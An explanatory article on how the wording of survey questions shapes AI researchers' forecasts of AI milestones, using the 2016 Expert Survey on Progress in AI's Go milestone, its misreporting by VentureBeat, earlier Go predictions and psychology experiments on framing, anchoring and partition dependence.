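# How question wording shapes expert forecasts of AI milestones, and the Go forecast in the 2016 survey

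## How AI researchers are asked when machines will match people

Researchers often try to predict when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability by asking the people who build it. Their questionnaires describe an achievement, such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee or doing every job that people do, and ask for a date or a probability. The longest-running of these surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research project, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying authors at the main machine learning conferences. The paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. AI Impacts published the fourth round, which had 1,580 respondents, in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

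The dates such a survey produces depend on what the respondents believe about AI, how the question describes the achievement, and whether it asks for a year or a probability. Two of the survey's questions, both about machines doing everything that people do, ought to get nearly the same answer, but the answers have been more than sixty years apart. Understanding that gap requires knowing what the questionnaire contains and how its answers become a headline.

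### The 2016 survey

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2018) reported the first round in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The survey took about 12 minutes, and respondents received a reward. The invitation did not mention the survey's content or goals, to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on the subject.

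The team compared public information on the respondents with the same information on 399 researchers who had not replied. The respondents had spent less time in the field (8.6 years on average against 11.1) and had fewer citations, but the two groups came from much the same regions. The comparison rules out a large bias from the traits the team measured, but not a bias from opinions, which the team could not look up. The respondents were machine learning researchers, 82% of them in universities, rather than a cross-section of everyone who works on AI or robotics.

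Each respondent got a random subset of the questions, so the team could ask far more questions than one person would be willing to answer. Only 24 to 52 people considered each narrow achievement, so a handful of unusual answers can shift its forecast date.

### What the researchers had to date

The most quoted question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption," meaning that a machine counts once it could do the work, whether or not any employer uses it.

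The term "high-level machine intelligence" came from an earlier poll of AI experts, reported in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). There it meant a machine able to do most human jobs "at least as well as a typical human." The 2016 survey set a stricter standard, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

Other respondents got a question about full automation of labor, the point when every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that someone could build machines to do the work "better and more cheaply than human workers." This question came last in a series. Respondents first estimated when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would become fully automatable. They then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to reach that point and estimated when it would.

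An occupation can naturally be seen as a bundle of tasks or one complicated task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every occupation, so full automation of labor should come no later than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team's fuller account of the results, treats this order as a matter of logic.

The third group of questions covered 32 milestones, narrow achievements each described in a sentence or a short paragraph. One was to fold laundry as well and as fast as the median employee of a clothing store. Others were to win the World Series of Poker, to match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and to write a song that experienced listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. Each respondent estimated when four milestones, chosen at random, would become feasible. Respondents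 were to count a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible years before anyone demonstrates it, which makes the forecasts hard to score.

AI Impacts also warns against reading the milestones and the occupations as one list. In the published charts, "math research" means a narrow task, proving publishable theorems. The survey didn't ask about the occupation of mathematician, but that question would presumably have drawn a later date, because the job involves more than proving theorems.

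### Two ways of asking for the same curve

In the idealised picture that forecasters use, a person who is unsure when something will happen has a cumulative probability curve in mind rather than a single date. The horizontal axis shows years from now, and the height of the curve at each year is the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve never falls, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2040.

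Asking for the whole curve would take too long, so respondents give three points on it, in answer to one of two types of question. The fixed-probabilities question asks how many years it will be until there is a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of the milestone. The fixed-years question asks how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. The appendix to the 2018 paper gives the middle date as 25 years, but the questionnaire and the tables of answers have 20. For HLMI, a typing error changed the last date to 40 years, and the later rounds kept the error so that results would stay comparable. Earlier surveys of AI timelines had used fixed probabilities, while psychologists who study forecasting tend to use fixed years.

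Take an invented respondent, Ana, who thinks it about as likely as not that machines will manage some task within 20 years. Asked the fixed-probabilities question, she answers a little over 6 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 47 years for 90%. Asked the fixed-years question, she answers 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 and 92% within 50. The two sets of numbers look different, but all of them lie on one rising curve:

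| Years from now | Ana's probability | Question that asks for this point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | fixed probabilities |
| 10 | 20% | fixed years |
| 20 | 50% | both |
| 47 | 90% | fixed probabilities |
| 50 | 92% | fixed years |

If a respondent had answered "20 years" when asked how long it would take for a milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached, but "30%" when asked how likely it was within 20 years, no single probability curve could have fit both answers.

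The survey splits respondents at random into two halves, shows each half one form of the question, and compares their answers. Because each person sees only one form, the results can't show whether any individual would give contradictory answers. But the random split means the two groups should hold similar views about AI, apart from chance differences, so a large and regular difference between their answers must come from the question.

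### From three answers to a headline date

The published dates come from a calculation that no respondent saw. Grace and colleagues first fitted a full curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, which suits waiting times because it assigns no probability before year zero and has a long right tail. Its density is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where t is the number of years, k sets the shape and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. Ana's answers fit a gamma curve with k = 2 and θ = 12 years, for which the cumulative probability is 1 − (1 + t/12) · e^(−t/12).

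A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and each respondent supplies three points, so the curve generally cannot pass through all of them. The team picked the curve with the smallest sum of squared gaps between its probabilities and the respondent's. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that this method can distort what individuals said. One respondent put a 90% chance on an event within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. By an informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. But substituting curves that pass through all three points exactly hardly changed the overall result.

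For each future year, the team then averages the probabilities from every respondent's curve. The resulting curve, the pooled forecast, gives the two question forms equal weight. The headline date is the year when the pooled forecast crosses 50%. For HLMI in the 2016 survey, that was 2061, 45 years away, and the same curve gave a 10% chance within 9 years.

The year when the pooled forecast reaches 50% can differ from the median, or middle, answer. Suppose three people put an even chance at 30, 40 and 300 years. The median answer is 40. But if all three curves have the same shape as Ana's, they give probabilities of about 65%, 50% and 2% at year 40, which average 39%. The pooled forecast does not reach 50% until about year 54. The 300-year answer makes this date 14 years later than the median, which would still be 40 if that person had said 60. Answers about AI are heavily skewed in this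 way, with a long tail of people who expect some things to take centuries.

Averaging the years would be worse, because there is no upper limit on the number a respondent can enter. In the 2023 round some people entered "never" or "infinity", which the team recorded as 100 million years. A few such entries would dominate an average of years, but in an average of probabilities each counts only as a zero. Adamczewski prefers to take the median of the curves at each year, though with very low confidence that this is an improvement.

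The word "median" in the 2018 paper's table of milestones is easy to misread. As AI Impacts explains, it refers to the 50% point of the pooled forecast, not to the middle answer. The same survey also yields a date of 2057 for HLMI, which is a median answer, but only among people who got the fixed-probabilities question. It therefore differs from the pooled date of 2061 in both the calculation and the set of people whose answers were used. The shaded band around the published curve is also easy to misread. It shows how precisely the survey measured the average. On Adamczewski's plots of the 2023 data, a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart.

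### Framing, definition and error

When two forecasts disagree, or a forecast differs from what later happened, the cause may be the framing of the question, the definition of the milestone, or the forecasters' judgement about AI. Different evidence is needed to test each of these explanations.

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused by how a question is asked, when the versions ask for the same thing or the answer to one logically constrains the answer to the other. The two forms of Ana's question are a clear example, because nothing about the future of AI could justify different curves.

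When surveys define the machine differently, their questions describe different events. Someone could consistently expect Müller and Bostrom's machine in 2045 and the 2016 survey's machine in 2070, since the second has to do more. Grace and colleagues noted that, other things being equal, surveys with the looser definition should produce earlier dates. The difference between HLMI and full automation of labor is harder to classify. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) call the gap between their forecasts a framing effect only insofar as both terms refer to the same event, and they allow that respondents may not have read them that way.

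A forecast can also be wrong by twenty years even when a group gives the same date under every wording and everyone understands the event the same way. Only time can reveal this kind of error, and someone has to judge whether the event has happened under the question's own terms, which forecasters call resolution. Skipping that step leads to false claims of error, as happened with the 2016 survey's milestone for a machine that learns Go from no more games than a human plays. A single milestone also reveals little about a forecaster's accuracy. Someone who gives an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years isn't proved wrong if it doesn't happen, but if they give the same forecast for forty milestones, about twenty should happen in that time.

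Grace and colleagues count the framing effects in their own survey as evidence against the forecasts, because an answer that changes with seemingly unimportant wording is a poor guide to the truth. They do not know which of the two question forms is more accurate, so the effects do not show whether researchers expect AI too early or too late. Adamczewski notes a more radical reading, in which answers this sensitive to wording mean the problem is less that experts disagree than that they lack a stable opinion for a survey to measure.

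Psychology experiments can help explain a framing effect because researchers ask people equivalent questions about simpler matters and vary one feature at a time. Randomised tests within the AI surveys can establish that the effect exists among AI researchers. Comparisons between surveys are weaker evidence of how forecast dates change with the definition of human-level AI, because the respondents and the year usually change too. Evidence of forecasting error has to come from milestones whose dates have arrived. Expert panels and forecasting tournaments that write their resolution rules in advance leave less doubt about what a question meant, so a missed forecast is harder to blame on its wording.

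## The Go question of 2016 and how it was misreported

One of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey concerned Go, a board game with simple rules but so many possible positions that computers mastered it long after chess. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. After that match, the surveyed researchers forecast when a machine would reach a harder goal in Go. News reports the following year wrongly claimed that they had not expected a machine to win at Go until 2027.

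### A machine that learns from as few games as a person

The milestone was to defeat the best Go players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played." The survey team noted that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. AI Impacts reprints this note with the rest of the wording.

By those figures, AlphaGo had played two thousand times as many games as Lee Sedol. It learned largely through self-play, in which a program plays copies of itself and adjusts its parameters so that moves from won games become more likely. Each adjustment is tiny, so the program needs an enormous number of games. A person learns far more from each game, partly because a teacher can explain a mistake in a sentence and the player can apply the lesson to positions that look quite different. Several other milestones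 in the survey also tested whether machines could learn from little experience, such as recognising an object after seeing a single labelled picture of it, or outplaying novices on half of all Atari video games after 20 minutes of practice.

Without the limit on training there would have been nothing left to forecast, because AlphaGo had already done it. In October 2015 the program won all five games against Fan Hui, the European champion, according to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*. The University of Alberta's list of computer Go results has AlphaGo beating Lee by four games to one, and then beating Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, by three to none. The survey fell between those last two matches:

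| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui 5–0 |
| January 2016 | DeepMind announces the result |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| 3 May to 28 June 2016 | Researchers answer the survey |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie 3–0 |
| May 2017 | The survey team releases the first version of its paper |

The respondents almost certainly knew about AlphaGo's match against Lee. More than 200 million people watched it, according to Google DeepMind (2026), and machine learning researchers had more reason than most to follow it. The full question also mentioned AlphaGo by name and its hundred million games. Some respondents may have skimmed past the training limit, and we can't tell from the published answers how many did. But the survey team had put the limit in the same sentence as the achievement, where it was hard to overlook.

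The paper contained a forecast about Go and appeared in the same month as the match against Ke Jie. Readers who had just seen news of the match could easily assume that the forecast concerned the same feat.

### One milestone, two dates

Forty-two people considered the Go milestone, about 21 for each form of the question if the split was even. The median answers, as AI Impacts reports them, were:

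| Question form | Median answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | 10% chance in 3.5 years, 50% in 8.5 years, 90% in 19.5 years |
| Fixed years | 10% chance within 10 years, 25% within 20 years, 60% within 50 years |

The disagreement is clearest at about 20 years. People who were asked for a year thought there was a 90% chance of the machine existing by then, while people who were asked for a probability put the chance at 25%.

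The same answers can be converted into the year when each group expected a 50% chance. The fixed-probabilities group gave this directly as 8.5 years after 2016, or about 2025. The fixed-years group gave a 25% chance at 20 years and 60% at 50 years. If the probability rises in a straight line between those points, it gains 35 percentage points in 30 years, so the 25 points needed to reach 50% take 30 × 25/35, or about 21 years. That puts the 50% chance about 41 years after the survey, near 2057.

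The gap of roughly 33 years comes from arithmetic on medians. The survey team did not publish it, and possibly no respondent held either view. The straight line is also a guess about what the group would have said for dates between 20 and 50 years out. But the true curve, whatever its shape, has to cross 50% somewhere in that interval, so the fixed-years date is at least 11 years later than the other group's.

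The Go answers illustrate the framing effect clearly, but the effect is usually smaller. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace* (Filan, 2021), Grace said that the difference between the two forms was usually "something like a decade." The same calculation as for Go gives a smaller gap for each of the other 31 milestones. The next widest, about 17 years, is for a machine that works out the physical laws of a virtual world. Because so few people answered each question, chance will have widened some gaps and narrowed others, and the widest of the 32 is likely to be one that it widened.

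Grace and colleagues published a single figure for the milestone, a pooled forecast of 17.6 years, or about 2034. Straight lines through the median answers give a rough idea of how this figure arises. At 17.6 years, the line for the fixed-probabilities group gives a probability of about 83%, and the line for the fixed-years group gives about 21%. These average 52%, close to the 50% that defines the pooled date, though the close match is partly luck because the team's own calculation used a fitted curve for each respondent. The date of 2034 is therefore a compromise between one group that thought the milestone very likely by then and another that thought it unlikely, but the published figure doesn't show this split.

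### The claim that experts had said 2027

VentureBeat (2017) reported that 1,634 experts had predicted "back in 2015" that a machine would beat a human player at Go by 2027. It said Google had managed this in 2017, "a full 10 years early."

The figure of 1,634 is the number of people the survey team invited. Of these, 352 responded, and only 42 of those considered Go. The year 2015 is when the invited researchers' conference papers appeared, not when the survey took place. VentureBeat also credited the report to Cornell University, which hosts the server where the team had posted its paper. The team worked at Oxford, Yale and AI Impacts.

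The most important mistake was to leave out the limit on training, so a forecast about a machine that learns as efficiently as a person was reported as one about any machine that wins. Dating the survey to 2015 made the story believable, because AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 would have disproved a forecast that no machine would beat a top player until 2027. But the survey began in May 2016, after the victory, so researchers could not have been asked to predict it.

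The origin of the year 2027 is unknown. VentureBeat gave no basis for it, and the Go answers give about 2025, 2034 or 2057, depending on how they are read. One guess is that the Go date was mixed up with the date for driving a truck, which is 2027 in the abstract of the first version of the paper by Grace and colleagues. However, VentureBeat discussed self-driving vehicles separately and gave them "12 years." Another guess is that the year came from the common remark, in early 2016, that Go had been expected to take another decade.

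Comparing AlphaGo's victories with the correct pooled date of 2034 would have been just as wrong, because AlphaGo had not done what the respondents were forecasting. The reported miss would also have been larger, at 17 or 18 years.

Other journalists read the paper more carefully. *Media discussion of 2016 ESPAI*, AI Impacts' list of coverage of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, has 23 entries. Its summary of the ZDNet article mentions that AlphaGo had played many more games than any human and that the survey question assumed equal practice. A reporter could therefore find and understand this condition from the published material.

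That summary is also the closest the survey's own team came to a correction. The list includes a blog, Human Cusp, which AI Impacts describes as noting that AI surpassed people at Go much faster than researchers had predicted. AI Impacts did not comment on that claim, but it did challenge another on the same list. MIT Technology Review had suggested that forecasts of about 40 years are suspect because they mark the end of a respondent's working life, and AI Impacts replied that it had found no evidence for this. The list does not include VentureBeat's article.

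Shortening a milestone's label can change what a forecast appears to be about. The table in the 2018 paper calls the milestone "Go (same training as human)", and without the words in brackets, the forecast appears to concern an event that had already happened. It was not the respondents who confused the two machines, so the episode is not evidence of a framing effect or of how well they forecast.

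### What people predicted before AlphaGo

AlphaGo did arrive earlier than many people had expected. The evidence for this comes from remarks and forecasts made outside the 2016 survey, which vary a good deal in subject and in how many people's views they reflect.

The most quoted prediction is from 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* reports that Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told The New York Times that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 19 years later. Hut's prediction was badly wrong, but it was one person's opinion, and he was not an AI researcher. He also hedged it with "may" and did not specify which humans the computer had to beat.

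People had some reason to be pessimistic in 1997. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* dates the first Go program to 1968, so programmers had already spent almost three decades on the game without coming close to beating the best players.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more careful estimate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Go programs had recently been improving by about one dan (a grade of playing strength) a year. Bostrom wrote that if that rate continued, they might beat the human world champion in about a decade. Progress sped up instead, and AlphaGo beat Lee two years after the book appeared and the top-ranked Ke Jie a year after that. DeepMind had applied new methods and a large company's resources to a problem on which progress had been gradual. Bostrom's arithmetic was sound, but he could not have predicted this effort from the past trend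 alone.

When DeepMind announced Fan Hui's defeat in January 2016, people in the field said they were surprised. *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) quoted Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, who said that researchers had been waiting for computers to master the game but "we did not expect this to happen so soon." According to Discover, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that the result was "five to 10 years ahead of what people were expecting", experts included. By March, the World Economic Forum's *Have we hit a major artificial intelligence milestone?* (2016) treated it as common knowledge that experts had predicted another decade before machines beat professional players.

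These statements agree, and Rossi worked for a different company, so she had no obvious motive to flatter DeepMind. But people made them after the event, when knowing the result can easily change memories of what everyone had expected. Hassabis also had an interest in making his laboratory's achievement look early. It is reasonable to conclude that many AI researchers were surprised, but none of these people reported a poll, so the familiar figure of a decade is an impression of what colleagues thought.

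There is a forecast with a recorded question and answer, but it covers only the last few months before the event. On 22 December 2015, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus about the coming year. The 131 participants gave the event a 90% chance, and it happened. They seem at first to have done far better than the experts.

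The Metaculus forecasters had an easier question, however, because a win against any professionally ranked player would count, whereas Bostrom had written about the world champion. The question also stayed open until 1 March 2016, about a month after DeepMind announced that its program had beaten a professional in five games out of five. A forecaster who updated in February needed little foresight to answer 90%. That figure would be impressive if the community had reached it by Christmas, but the final percentage alone doesn't show when the forecasters became confident.

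| When | Forecast | Whose | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | One astrophysicist | A computer beats humans at Go | AlphaGo beat Lee after 19 years |
| 2014 | About 10 years if the trend continued | One philosopher | A program beats the world champion | AlphaGo beat Lee after 2 years and Ke after 3 |
| December 2015 to March 2016 | 90% | 131 Metaculus users | A program beats any ranked professional during 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016 |

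None of these is a survey of AI researchers, and none used two versions of a question, so they can't show a framing effect. They are evidence that some forecasters predicted dates that were too late, but fairly weak evidence of how late the field's predictions were as a whole.

### Whether a machine has met the milestone

The 2016 respondents forecast when a machine would learn Go from a human number of games, and whether that milestone has been reached must be judged separately. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, made progress towards it. DeepMind reported in October 2017 that AlphaGo Zero had learned without any human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. Its 4.9 million games were about a twentieth of the total in the survey's note, but still almost a hundred times as many as Lee had played.

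The survey asked when the milestone would be feasible, not when someone would demonstrate it, and laboratories may have little reason to build a system that meets it. AlphaGo has already beaten the best human players, and DeepMind retired it in 2017. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weaker evidence that the milestone is not yet feasible than it would be for a product that many companies are competing to sell.

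Judging the milestone also requires deciding what counts as a game. AI Impacts reused the wording in its 2022 survey, as Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* recounts, so the decision has to rest on the 2016 text. Self-play games clearly count, because the note uses them to measure AlphaGo's practice. Other cases are less clear, such as rotated and reflected copies of games. Each Go position has eight equivalent versions, so a programmer could turn 50,000 games into 400,000 training examples without any new play. A strict judge might count all 400,000 as games, while a more lenient one might count only the original 50,000, since a person also recognises the same pattern in a different corner of the board.

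Simulated games raise a similar difficulty. During a match, a Go program looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves internally, much as a human player imagines them. The limit applies to training, so looking ahead to choose a move should be allowed. But if the program also learns from those sequences and uses what it learns to improve its later play, it is hard to distinguish from a program that trains by self-play. Applying the limit would then mean counting the imagined games, which nobody did for Lee.

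Pretraining, in which a system first learns from a large body of general material, is the hardest case for the Go milestone's wording because it is now the normal way to build AI systems. The survey team stated what prior training was allowed in several other milestones. For playing an unfamiliar computer game after ten minutes of practice, respondents read that "the system may train on other games." The Go milestone has no such sentence. One could infer that the team meant to forbid other training, since it gave permission elsewhere. But taken literally, the limit covers only the number of games, so a system could read any amount of text first.

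The comparison with Lee supports the more permissive reading. His 50,000 games include only those he played, not the books, lessons and records of other people's games that he studied. If that study doesn't count towards his total, a machine should presumably be allowed to read about Go too. But a large collection of internet text may contain the moves of a great many recorded games, and training on millions of them would defeat the purpose of the limit. A fair test would need a rule about game records in the pretraining data, which the 2016 question doesn't include.

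The first date in the fixed-years question, ten years after the survey, fell in mid-2026. The median respondent to that question gave the milestone a 10% chance of being feasible by then. A straight line through the other group's medians gives about 55%. If no leading laboratory could have built such a machine by that date, the 10% forecast was better, but not by much. It gave that outcome a 90% chance, only twice the 45% implied by the other forecast. The pooled date of 2034 has not arrived, so it is too soon to call the survey's Go forecast early or late.

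## Psychology experiments on why equivalent questions get different answers

The two groups gave dates about 33 years apart for the same Go milestone. Since the 1970s, psychologists have produced similar disagreements by changing the wording of questions about cars, diseases and distances. For most of these subjects, the experimenters could look up the right answer and check which wording led people further from it.

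### Listing the parts of an event

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways a system can fail, with related causes grouped into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that won't start. Some students saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw the same tree without three of the named branches. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

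A student who saw the short tree should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", since a flat battery is still a problem when nobody has listed it. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, gave the average answers, shown here as percentages:

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Short tree 1 (29 students) | Short tree 2 (26 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | not listed |
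| Starting system | 19.5 | not listed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | not listed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | not listed | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | not listed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | not listed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

With the first short tree, the share given to "all other problems" should have risen by 39 percentage points, but it rose by about 6. The students gave most of the missing share to the causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a short tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

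Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, written s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

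Describing an event by its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support, s, because naming the parts brings to mind evidence that the general description doesn't. If A covers the same possibilities as A₁ and A₂ together, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂).

The formula makes the probabilities of two possibilities add up to 100%, but with three or more possibilities the total can be higher. Suppose exactly one of three causes is at work, and each has a support of 2 when named. If a person judges the first cause against "one of the others", the two unnamed causes might have a joint support of 3 instead of 4, so the first cause gets 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The same happens for the other two, and the three probabilities add up to 120%.

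Under the formula, the odds of A against B are s(A)/s(B), so the change in odds in the fault-tree study measures how much the relative support changed. Students who saw the first short tree gave "all other problems" odds of about 0.16 (14.0 to 86.0). For students who saw the same causes spelled out, the odds were about 0.88 (46.8 to 53.2). Naming three branches therefore multiplied the odds by about five, and the second short tree gives almost the same factor. The calculation uses group averages, so it is only a rough guide to any one student's judgment.

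### From car parts to occupations

Respondents answered questions about particular occupations before the question about full automation of labor. Based on support theory, this order could have led them to give later dates for full automation. This is an inference from the theory, since none of these experiments included questions about jobs or machines.

Let A be the statement that machines could do every occupation by some year, and B the statement that there is at least one occupation they couldn't do by then. B is true if machines can't do surgery, or can't do AI research, or can't do any one of hundreds of other jobs. Naming a few hard occupations unpacks B and raises its support. It doesn't raise the support for A in the same way, because A is true only if machines can do every job, so the judged probability of A should fall. If both statements start with a support of 3, A has a probability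 of 50%. If naming some hard jobs triples the support for B to 9, the probability of A falls to 3/(3 + 9), or 25%.

The delay in years depends on the shape of a person's probability curve. Ana, the invented respondent from the first section, reached 50% at 20 years. If the support for "not yet" tripled at every date, her new curve would reach 50% where the old one reached 75%, at about 32 years, which is a delay of about 12 years. For someone less certain of the timing, whose probability rose by only one percentage point a year, the delay would be 25 years. This kind of effect therefore causes the longest delays for people with flat curves, and many forecasts of full automation are very flat.

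The probability roughly tripled when Fischhoff and his colleagues repeated the fault-tree study with professional mechanics. But a longer description doesn't always raise a probability. Adding detail to the branches of the tree had only small effects, while participants judged a branch more important when it was split in two. So the number of separate headings may matter more than the amount of text.

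In *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004), Steven Sloman, Yuval Rottenstreich and colleagues found that listing examples of an event can lower its judged probability instead of raising it. People judged death from disease less likely when the description listed less typical fatal diseases, such as cirrhosis, followed by "or any other disease", than when it said only "disease". Less typical examples bring little supporting evidence to mind, and they may draw attention away from stronger examples.

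Whether the survey's dates move earlier or later would therefore depend on the occupations. A retail salesperson is a weak example of a job that machines can't do, and mentioning it might even make full automation seem closer. But respondents also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, which is likely to be a very strong example. On balance the theory predicts later dates, but it doesn't predict the size of the delay, which could be two years or fifty.

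### Starting from the number in the question

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, described several shortcuts that people use to judge probabilities and quantities. One is anchoring, in which a person starts from an available number and adjusts it too little. The 1974 version of the paper, published in *Science*, includes a well-known demonstration. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

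The number on the wheel clearly gave no information about the United Nations, but the numbers in a survey question are harder to dismiss. A researcher asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years may reasonably suppose that the survey team considers these the interesting dates.

The two survey forms also give people different starting points. When asked for the year with a 90% chance, a person may start from a best guess for the date and move later. When asked for the probability by a given year, the same person may start from 50% and adjust. If people adjust too little, the first form produces a probability curve that is too steep, with the 10% and 90% dates too close together, while the second produces a curve that is too flat.

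The *Science* paper describes a direct test of this idea with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values they thought had a 10% chance of being above, or below, the true figure. The experimenters showed the group's median values to a second group, who gave the odds for each. If the form of the question had made no difference, the second group would have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, much closer to even odds.

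The first group, who chose values, were overconfident. Events they had given a 10% chance turned out to be true 24% of the time. The second group, who chose probabilities, were too cautious, though by a smaller margin. They gave events an average probability of 34%, and these were true 26% of the time.

Other experiments confirm the overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains an unknown figure, the figure should fall outside that range 2% of the time. Slovic and colleagues reported that it falls outside 20 to 50% of the time, across many kinds of people and questions.

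Anchoring could therefore explain why fixed-probabilities answers produce steeper curves than fixed-years answers, but it doesn't explain the whole Go result. If the fixed-years group had only been pulled towards even odds, its answer for about 20 years should have been between 50% and the other group's 90%, but it was 25%. That pull also wouldn't change the date a group gives even odds, and the two groups' 50% dates for Go were decades apart.

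The whole curve had moved later, so there must be another cause. Perhaps asking "in how many years will there be a 90% chance?" implies that the chance will reach 90%, and so prompts people to imagine how the machine arrives. Asking whether it will exist within 20 years leaves more room to think of reasons why it might not. This is a guess, but it fits well with support theory.

### Which form is more accurate

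Experiments comparing the accuracy of the two forms have had conflicting results. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had participants choose the value of an uncertain quantity that matched a fixed probability, shown on a wheel, and also judge the probability of a fixed value. When the quantity is a number of years, these are the survey's fixed-probabilities and fixed-years questions.

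Fixed values worked slightly but consistently better. Participants gave more accurate and precise estimates, and their answers were more often in a logical order, with larger values getting larger cumulative probabilities. They also answered slightly faster with fixed values, and most preferred them.

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, recommended fixed probabilities instead. They gave 1,147 people recruited online a series of real forecasting questions, including one about the price of a US dollar in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. In the fixed-values version, people divided 100% among five price ranges, from "less than 80" to "95 or more". In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave five prices that they thought the dollar had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below.

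To find out which form better identified good forecasters, the researchers surveyed the same people several times and checked whether those who did well once did well again. With fixed probabilities, the correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys was 0.58, and accuracy in the three surveys in between explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in those two. With fixed values, the figures were 0.26 and 17%.

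The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu and colleagues were measuring consistency. A form of question can separate good forecasters from bad ones even if it makes everyone's forecasts ten years too early. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two forms by different rules, so part of the gap may come from the scoring. In their simulations, the rule for fixed values narrowed the spread of people's scores when a question turned out as expected, which makes differences in skill harder to see.

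Fixed probabilities confused some participants. Their five values should have risen from the 5% answer to the 95% answer, but some people gave them in reverse order, and others gave values that rose and then fell. In an AI survey, the equivalent mistake would be to put the 90% date before the 10% date.

Neither comparison settles which of the two AI forecasts to believe. Abbas and colleagues found fixed-years answers slightly more accurate, which is a modest reason to prefer the later Go forecast, since it came from fixed-years questions. But such a small difference in accuracy can't justify choosing between dates that are decades apart.

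Questions about when an event will happen more closely match those in the AI surveys. *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, a dissertation supervised by the psychologists Thomas Wallsten and Michael Dougherty, examines such questions. Its experiments compared using the same fixed dates for everyone with using randomly chosen dates. Individual forecasts were more accurate with fixed dates, but group averages were more accurate with random dates.

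Equivalent questions probably get different answers because of partition dependence, a tendency to spread probability too evenly over whatever intervals a question offers. Asking about dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead divides the future into four intervals. A person with no idea might give each of them 25%, which puts the 50% point at 20 years. With dates of 50, 100 and 200 years, the same person's 50% point would be at 100 years. If everyone gets the same dates, their errors go the same way and averaging can't remove them, but random dates let some of the errors cancel.

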